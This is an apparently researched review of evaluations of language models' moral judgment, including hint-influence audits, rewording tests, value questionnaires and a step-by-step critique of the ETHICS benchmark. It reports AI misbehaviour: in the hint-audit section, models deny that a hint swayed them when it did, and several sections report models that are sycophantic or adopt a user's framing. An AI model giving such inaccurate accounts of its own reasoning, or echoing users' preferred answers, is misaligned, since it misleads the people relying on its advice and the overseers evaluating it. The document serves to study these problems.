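Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended thinking off, had the largest overall pull, −0.91, so it said "no" to nearly everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, while the model's verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall pull of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a verdict attachment of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. A pull away from the word "yes" may have hidden this in the ordinary format. An evaluator who only compared "approve" with "oppose" questions would have ranked Sonnet 4.5 worst and Luna among the best. More reasoning reduced some of these effects, but Luna's verdict attachment was still +0.22 at the highest setting tested.

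Many builders deal with wording effects by averaging over several versions of a question, but whether this works depends on what varies between versions. If every version asks "Is this acceptable?", shuffling the order and the labels leaves verdict attachment in the score, because affirming always means approving. Averaging over "approve" and "oppose" questions cancels it, but the average may then be meaningless. A model that answers "yes" to every question scores 50 percent on every dilemma, the same as a model that rates every case as evenly balanced. On item 3, it would come within ten points of the raters' split even though its answers don't depend on the case.

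An average is therefore worth reporting only if it differs between cases in a way that another method confirms. The models in Huang's study mostly passed this test. Besides answering binary questions, they rated each course of action on numerical scales and stated their decisions in free text, which a separate model sorted into one course or the other. Across the dilemmas, the free-text decisions typically correlated at 0.87 with both the ratings and the averaged binary answers. So these models ordered the cases fairly coherently, even when a single binary question measured that ordering badly. The evidence covers at most 18 dilemmas per comparison, all established ones that the models had probably seen in training.

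Contested cases suffer most from response habits. Huang models the share of favorable answers with a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

share in favor = 1 / (1 + e^(−(stance ± pull) / spread))

The sign is plus when the habit favors the act and minus when it opposes it. "Stance" here comes from the numerical ratings, and a small spread means the model switches sharply from one verdict to the other. With a hypothetical pull of 0.3 and spread of 0.2, a model with a stance of 0.9 gives the favorable answer 99.8 percent of the time under one wording and 95 percent under the other. With a stance of 0.1, the same model's figures are 88 and 27 percent. A model with strong response habits can therefore look robust on a benchmark of easy cases. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, showed almost no overall pull, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it, and the fitted curves suggest two sizeable habits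 that offset each other.

### Hints in opposite directions

People who ask for moral advice often hint at the answer they want. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested models with no hint, with a hint toward option A and with the matching hint toward option B. The hints included a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a supposed survey result and three worked examples. In one task, models chose which of two groups to save from death. The other tasks came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices.

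On average, a hint changed how often models chose an option by 15.0 percentage points on the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the questions without a hint changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose one group 47 percent of the time without a hint. Adding one sentence about what a helpful assistant would favor changed this to 2 or 95 percent, depending on the direction of the hint.

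Pairs of opposite hints can reveal a bias that a plain score misses. On the rescue task and BBQ, about 40 percent of the conditions that looked neutral without a hint were significantly easier to push one way than the other. Some hints also backfired, accounting for 17.7 percent of the statistically significant effects on the rescue task and 10.5 percent on BBQ, compared with 0.2 percent on DailyDilemmas. When the researchers asked models about a sample of these choices afterward, the models identified the hint but denied that it had affected them in 78 percent of significant backfires. Asking the model is therefore not a reliable way for a builder to find out whether a hint mattered.

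The BBQ figure probably overstates the problem for moral advice. Blandfort and colleagues removed the answer "unknown", which is often the correct one in the original test. A model that has to guess which of two people did something bad, with no evidence about either, has little to base its answer on except the hint. On DailyDilemmas, which is closer to ordinary advice, the shift was smaller and backfires almost disappeared.

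### When a verdict should change

Defenders of these models can reply that good judgment depends on context. For example, the woman in item 3 looks different if she reported her brother only after he refused to lend her money. Blandfort and colleagues accept that a model may be right to respond to a user's needs or to credible evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate edits that preserve a dilemma from edits that add to it. One of their persuasive lines, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", is some evidence of a pattern, so a model that becomes harsher after reading it may be judging well.

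A model can also fail to change its verdict when a rewording changes the meaning. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 scenarios from earlier studies by altering a few words, or even one letter. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

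| | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, changed scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur (Llama trained on psychology experiments) | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In one scenario, a man cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". When this became "to shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People also turned against a campaign to free prisoners once the prisoners were "rightfully" convicted, while GPT-4o-mini still rated it 3.81.

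These are old models, and some of the new sentences are bizarre, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People may have missed some changes too, since their average rating for helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection was positive (1.76). The result is still a serious warning about familiar items, because a near-perfect correlation with human ratings on the original sentences did not rule out that a model was overlooking what they said.

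GPT-4o-mini's near-constant ratings would score very well on a test that measured only whether verdicts stay the same. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method and concludes that such tests are better at detecting failures than at certifying success. It tested whether eight models identified the same moral features in 1,000 cases after irrelevant changes. The number of features they identified often changed, but the content of those features stayed largely the same.

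Builders can address this by testing edits that should reverse the verdict and edits that should leave it unchanged, then subtracting the percentage of verdicts that change in the second set from the percentage that change in the first. A model that never changes its verdict scores 0. A model that answers at random also scores about 0, because it changes its verdict on about half of each set. A model that reverses its verdict on 78 percent of the relevant edits and 6 percent of the irrelevant ones scores 72. Builders should also rerun unedited items to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

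Deciding which edits belong in which set is harder. A builder should do this before seeing any model's answers, by asking raters whether each edit gives a reason to change the verdict. Whether the edit changed their own verdict is a different question, because people are also swayed by things they would call irrelevant. *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that human choices in moral tasks show similar reversals when the framing or order changes. Nearly everyone will agree that the printed order is irrelevant, and probably also that it matters whether the wallet in item 4 contained cash or only a library card. Edits that raters disagree about belong in a separate group, where a change of verdict doesn't count as an error.

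How a model should respond to irrelevant edits also depends on what its score is meant to show. The edits should have no effect if the claim is that the model's judgments are reasonable. If the claim is that the model predicts people's verdicts, its answers should change when people's do, even if people have bad reasons for changing theirs. A builder who makes the second claim needs human ratings of both the original and edited versions, with different people rating each, as in the study by Schröder and colleagues.

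### Questionnaires written for people

Psychologists have tested questionnaires about moral values on thousands of people, and some researchers have given the same questionnaires to models. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much someone cares about concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity. They found that the models' answers didn't predict how they judged short stories about people who violate those concerns. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, summarize that study differently, as finding reasonable validity but low reliability. Because the 2024 study covered only two models, it could not show whether models that score higher on a value also act on it more.

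Jung and colleagues ran a broader test with 17 models and three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral foundations. To check reliability, they rephrased the items, reversed the order of the answer options and changed the final punctuation. Most models were as consistent across the rephrased items as 150 American participants. Changing a colon to a question mark usually left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the answer options reduced consistency much more, and in the worst case Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate.

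They then looked for correlations that psychologists find among people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (0.47). Respect for authority was associated with more "benevolent" sexism, the view that women need men's protection (0.43), and concern for fairness with less hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations have the expected sign, but none reaches the roughly 0.48 needed for statistical significance with 17 models. The questionnaires also share a format, so the correlations are weak convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence could come from comparing the scores with general ability. If larger models simply recognize offensive statements more often, the scores should correlate about as strongly with general ability as with each other.

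The questionnaire scores did not match what the models did in more realistic tasks. The researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and advise people with moral dilemmas. The correlations between the scores and behavior in these tasks were weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that focused on their warmth and generosity. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

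Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, the sexism questionnaire measures something different in a model than in a person, because the score would partly reflect whether the model recognizes a statement it has been trained to reject. But a weak correlation doesn't show which of the two measures is wrong, and the comparison tasks could also be at fault. Each questionnaire had only one comparison task, the letters were scored by counting gendered words, and GPT-4o scored the moral advice.

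Human validation studies also depend on differences between people, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for models. Researchers can treat each model as one individual, as Jung and colleagues did, but their 17 models are a very small sample, and several are closely related. Or they can prompt one model to play many characters, but the results may depend on which characters they choose. A questionnaire's validity for people is a poor reason to trust its scores for models until someone shows that those scores predict something else about the models.

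Rankings may be more dependable than scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of legitimate actions that reflect different cultural values. Changing the model's role, the topic, the language or the temperature moved some scores by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. A builder with results like these could claim that one model is more traditional than another on this test, but not that a model gives the traditional answer 60 percent of the time in general. But the ranking may not hold in other formats. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

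### Stated values and choices

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that models and people report with those reflected in their choices. Ten models and 47 people filled in a standard questionnaire on ten values, including security, power and benevolence. They then chose what to do in situations from Reddit, with four options that each expressed a different value. For each respondent, the researchers correlated the ten questionnaire scores with how often the respondent chose each value. The average correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

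The gap between stated and chosen values is therefore not unique to models. It may also reflect the options more than the respondents. In one item, a separated parent is upset that their three-year-old will meet the father's new partner. The parent can insist on being consulted about all such plans, or propose a meeting to clarify what the two parents had agreed. Someone who values power might still choose the meeting because it is more likely to work. This would also explain why the models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, and why the average person's choices correlated 0.99 with the average model's. Individual people differed far more. When five questions came up again in the same session, people repeated their answer only 69 percent of the time, so some of the weak correlation for people is measurement error.

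The "doing" in the study's title was only choosing from a list. A model that picks the most considerate option may still help a user write a cruel message. Evidence about behavior has to come from tasks the model carries out without first being told that its values are being tested. The reference letters meet this condition, although the researchers still wrote the requests.

### More consistent without better judgment

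An October 2026 experiment by Google DeepMind researchers shows why a stable verdict is not always a good sign. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue better about moral dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, from the standpoint of a given ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs and was rewarded for those it judged best. Consistent verdicts were not rewarded directly. Training made the model's answers more decisive, with far more uses of "must" and "should".

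| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

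The model became more than twice as stable on the usual order check, but it was no better at resisting a one-sided story and accepted users' assumptions slightly more often. The last two changes are small, and choosing the moral of a fable is a doubtful measure of moral judgment. The researchers also trained only one size of model, once with each setup. However, they got a similar pattern without any training by putting four examples in the prompt. This cut order-related changes to 2.1 percent and raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0 percent, although it also made the model side with the narrator less often.

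The gain in consistency didn't extend to judging which of two arguments on other topics was better. Reversing the arguments' order changed the trained model's preference in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may rely on whatever premise the user supplies, though they did not test this. In item 3, such a model could condemn the woman if she writes that she "betrayed" her brother and approve if she writes that she "reported a crime", even if reversing the printed order changed neither answer. Builders who use an order check to train or select models should also test those models on other kinds of edits, including each case retold by the other party.

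## A worked assessment of the ETHICS benchmark

ETHICS suits a worked assessment because researchers still rely on it and have examined it in several ways. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses it, under the heading "ethical concerns", to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 of its items to check whether social pressure pushes a model toward or away from the benchmark's answers, without treating those answers as objective moral truth. This second use requires much less of ETHICS, because any fixed and sensible answer can serve as the starting point.

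### Five parts and a consensus filter

Hendrycks and colleagues collected more than 130,000 examples in five parts.

| Part | What the model judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | Feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse is reasonable, or whether a duty fits a role | Not preparing for a meeting because "I'm not in the mood" |
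| Justice | Whether a reason justifies unusual treatment or a claim to deserve something | Deserving a new car from the boss for cleaning her house daily |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Hide-and-seek that makes a little brother giggle, or that tires him out for a nap |
| Virtue ethics | Whether someone's behavior shows a given trait | Holding an elevator for a running man, and "polite" |

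Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples after passing a qualification test. They often wrote examples in sets, such as one request followed by several excuses, some reasonable and some not. The longer commonsense cases came from the Reddit forum that *Scruples* also uses, and the researchers kept only posts on which nearly all voters agreed. Other workers relabeled the crowdworkers' examples, and the researchers discarded those that didn't reach a threshold of agreement, such as four out of five. They also set aside a harder group of test items whose answers simple verbal cues don't reveal.

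Requiring four out of five workers to agree removes fewer disputed items than it seems to. Suppose a population splits six to four on a case, as the panel did on item 3. At least four of five randomly chosen workers will still give the same answer 42 percent of the time, and about a fifth of those agreements will be on the minority's answer. If the population splits seven to three, the case will meet the threshold more than half the time. ETHICS therefore probably contains a fair number of disputed cases labeled as if everyone agreed.

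Hendrycks and colleagues did not save the raw data for ETHICS, so nobody can now check the original votes on individual items. They had raters in India judge some of the items, and these raters mostly agreed with the labels. They also state that the dataset isn't meant for disputed moral questions, so they never offered it as a benchmark of contested judgment.

### What a score was supposed to show

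Hendrycks and colleagues said that ETHICS assesses a model's knowledge of basic moral concepts by having it predict widespread moral judgments. They also hoped this ability would help developers steer chatbots and eventually restrain AI agents. In Kane's terms, the claim about prediction depends mainly on scoring and generalization, while the hope about steering also requires extrapolation from the model's test answers to its behavior.

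The original scores are of historical interest. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71 percent on the ordinary test items and 48 percent on the harder ones. The scoring lowered these averages because, in the justice, deontology and virtue parts, a model earned credit only if it got every item in a group right. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) used the same methods to build and score a Japanese dataset, and GPT-4o got only 44.5 percent of its virtue groups right. Each virtue group has five items, so a model that judged 85 percent of single items correctly would score about the same if its mistakes were independent.

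Newer studies often score single items, so their results can't be compared directly with the older ones. In *ProMoral-Bench*, four models from 2025 scored between 92 and 96 percent on commonsense items, each with its best prompt. A few doubtful labels could reverse the order of models with scores this close.

### Do the items test the theories they name?

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both trained as academic philosophers, make two objections to building a benchmark around moral theories. First, they doubt that people who act well do so by applying a general theory. They cite a review of more than 1,200 psychology papers, which found that researchers had learned far more about how people think about morality than about how they behave. Second, philosophers devise moral theories to organize moral considerations, not to serve as psychological constructs,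 so a theory's standing in philosophy is no evidence that "deontology" names an attribute a model can have more or less of.

They also argue that the items don't measure adherence to the theories. The deontology items test whether a model recognizes ordinary duties, the utilitarianism items whether it can tell what is pleasant, and the virtue items whether it can identify character traits. Every major theory has room for duties, pleasure and character, but the theories differ in which of these they treat as fundamental. A rule utilitarian, who favors whatever rules have the best consequences, could agree with a Kantian about every excuse in the deontology part. They would disagree about why the duty exists, which no item tests. The utilitarianism part is even narrower, because only hedonists think pleasure and pain are all that count.

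The best defense of ETHICS is that Hendrycks and colleagues were aiming at widely shared judgments. For that purpose, the moral theories only have to serve as a checklist of what people commonly care about, and a model can do well without following any of them. Kantians and utilitarians can agree, for example, that "I'm not in the mood" is a poor excuse for missing a duty at work.

This answers the objection about adherence, but it means the builders can no longer interpret the scores in some natural ways. They can't conclude that a model is a deontologist from a high score on the deontology part, or that it neglects consequences from a low score on the utilitarianism part. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* goes further than the reply allows when it counts a preference for the more pleasant situation as a result about ethics. A nap may be less fun than a game, but neither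 involves doing anything wrong. The reply also gives no reason to average the five parts into one number.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin suggest an updated moral foundations questionnaire as a better starting point, because psychologists have validated it across cultures. That advice looks weaker now that Jung and colleagues have found that models' scores on questionnaires written for people did not predict their behavior in more realistic tasks.

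### Doubtful items and labels

Appealing to shared judgments does not prevent bad items. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin relabeled 100 randomly chosen items from each of the three parts named after theories. They disagreed with the label on 19 percent of the utilitarian pairs, and thought that 17 percent of the utilitarian items and 8 percent of the deontology items lacked context. A model could answer 18 percent of the deontology items just by detecting a physical impossibility.

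With samples of 100, the true rate of disagreement on utilitarian pairs could be from about 12 to 28 percent. The two philosophers describe their labels as more "expert" than the crowdworkers', but philosophical training gives nobody special authority on which of two scenarios is more pleasant. The 19 percent disagreement is better read as evidence that the judgments aren't widely shared than as a count of wrong answers. That is still a serious problem for a benchmark of widely shared judgments.

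Other studies also found problems with the utilitarian part. Takeshita and Rzepka report a rater kappa of 0.18 for their Japanese version of it, compared with 0.59 to 0.78 for the other parts, and attribute the low agreement to people's differing ideas of well-being. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had open models label items from four parts of ETHICS without human labels, by searching for the set of answers that best predicted one another. Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched the key on 86 percent of commonsense items but only 60 percent of utilitarian ones. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but comparing two afternoons involves little weighing, and a disputable key would have the same effect.

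However, the utilitarian labels can't be mostly noise. A larger Llama model matched 82 percent of them by the same method. GPT-4o matched 93 percent of the Japanese ones, from which Takeshita and Rzepka had removed examples on which their raters disagreed.

### Five hundred items judged again

Machidon and colleagues provide the best available evidence on whether new raters agree about ETHICS items. They chose items that seemed to depend on a moral consideration, rather than a random sample, because they thought many ETHICS items were too shallow for a study of moral reasons.

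Each item had three raters, and any two of them gave the same label 88.1 percent of the time (Fleiss' kappa = 0.755). If every item received three valid labels, the raters split two to one on about 18 percent of the items. That is a high rate for a benchmark whose builders discarded disputed items. The selection may have favored harder cases, and the raters came from Central Europe, while the original workers came from English-speaking countries. Disputed items that the original filter missed could also explain some of the splits.

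The three frontier models' reported kappas, from 0.849 to 0.857, aren't comparable with kappa among the raters, which was much lower. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 22 percent for the models and 51 percent for the raters. The models matched the majority label on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of items, so if their chance agreement were also 51 percent, their kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77. The majority label is also an easier target than another rater's label.

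Machidon and colleagues kept the original item identifiers but don't report how often their new majority label matched the original ETHICS label. That comparison would be the most direct test of the answer key, and it would require no new ratings.

### Same verdict, different reasons

Raters and models could choose several moral principles as their reasons on some questions but only one main reason on others. The table gives the average overlap in principles (shared choices divided by all choices made) and the share of pairs who chose the same main reason.

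| | Two raters | A rater and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Deontology: principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Deontology: main reason | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice: main reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement with people's verdicts is not the same as alignment with their moral outlook. The low overlap between raters and models on principles is weaker support for this than it seems, because two raters overlapped only slightly more. In all four rows, the rater–model figure is between 83 and 89 percent of the rater–rater figure, so most of the gap to perfect agreement would remain if another person replaced the model. The rater–model figures also combine frontier models with smaller open ones, which may have lowered them.

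Overlap is also a strict measure. Suppose two raters object to keeping the cash from a stranger's wallet. If one marks only harm and the other marks harm, justice and dishonesty, their overlap is only 0.33, although they share a main reason. Five raters form only ten pairs, so one rater who habitually ticks many boxes could noticeably lower the average.

Systematic differences are more persuasive than low overlap, because random ticking would not produce them. On the deontology items, raters most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty (37.9 percent of their choices), while frontier models most often called it morally wrong (57.0 percent). Raters cited promise-keeping more than any other principle on these items, and models cited it much less. On commonsense items, respect made up 25.7 percent of frontier models' mentions and 18.4 percent of raters'. However, the question about the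 main reason allowed only one answer. The toll-booth excuse is both irrelevant and morally shocking, so part of the difference may come from which label respondents thought fit best.

Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Similarly, raters may tick a principle that justifies a verdict they reached some other way.

The modest conclusion that verdicts can match while the stated reasons differ is sound, since a few clear cases are enough to establish it. The evidence is much weaker for the further claim that models have "a narrower and differently weighted moral vocabulary" than people. The three frontier models resemble one another closely, but five raters with similar backgrounds are too few to show how much people's reasons vary. A larger and more varied panel might include many people who reason as the models do.

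### Moral knowledge and conduct

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a team that included two of the creators of ETHICS tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability. They combined chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which had a rank correlation of 0.82 with ETHICS scores. The capability score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the 12 tests, so a typical test would correlate with it at about 0.84, the square root of that share. By this measure, ETHICS is barely distinguishable from another test of general ability.

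The correlation between ETHICS scores and general capability is tolerable for claims about moral knowledge, since models with more knowledge of the world should also have more knowledge of what people condemn. It is a serious problem for claims about character. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer. If both correlations come from the same models, the correlation between ETHICS scores and resistance to sycophancy must lie between −0.97 and −0.13, which means that models with higher ETHICS scores tended to be more sycophantic. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationship may have changed, but a high ETHICS score was not a good reason to expect a model to resist sycophancy.

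ETHICS does better on robustness to rewording. *ProMoral-Bench* includes 200 pairs made by slightly editing ETHICS items, half with edits that should reverse the verdict and half with edits that shouldn't. With the most stable prompts, accuracy usually fell by only two to five points. Members of the research team checked the labels, so outside raters have yet to confirm which edits should change the verdict.

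### The assessment, step by step

Taken together, the claims in the last column show that a model with a high ETHICS score can predict how English-speaking crowdworkers around 2020 judged short, mostly uncontroversial cases.

| Step | What the evidence supports | What is missing | A claim ETHICS could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the claim | The builders aimed at knowledge of basic concepts and widespread judgments | A reason to treat five different tasks as one attribute | The model predicts common verdicts, reported separately for each part |
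| Choosing cases | Many everyday cases involving duties, fairness, pleasure and character | Disputed cases, and a check for items that need more context or no moral judgment | The result applies to short cases that passed a consensus filter |
| Choosing raters | Qualified workers in three countries, with a check in India | The workers' moral outlooks, and broader panels | The verdicts are those of workers like these, not of people everywhere |
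| Measuring agreement | New raters agreed on 88.1 percent of labels in a selected subset | The original votes, retests, and a comparison of new and old labels | Most of the verdicts are probably widely shared, with more doubt about the utilitarian part |
| Scoring | A single label is adequate where nearly everyone agrees | Rating distributions, which the builders can't recover | The score counts matches with a label and shows nothing about how opinion divides |
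| Finding the ceiling | Rough estimates from new panels are possible | Several independent ratings for a random sample of items | Small gaps between top models are inconclusive, and no score shows human-level moral judgment |
| Testing against other evidence | Verdicts mostly survive small edits, and scores closely track general ability | Evidence that scores predict conduct, and a better test of reasons | The model knows what many people would say, whether or not it acts on it |
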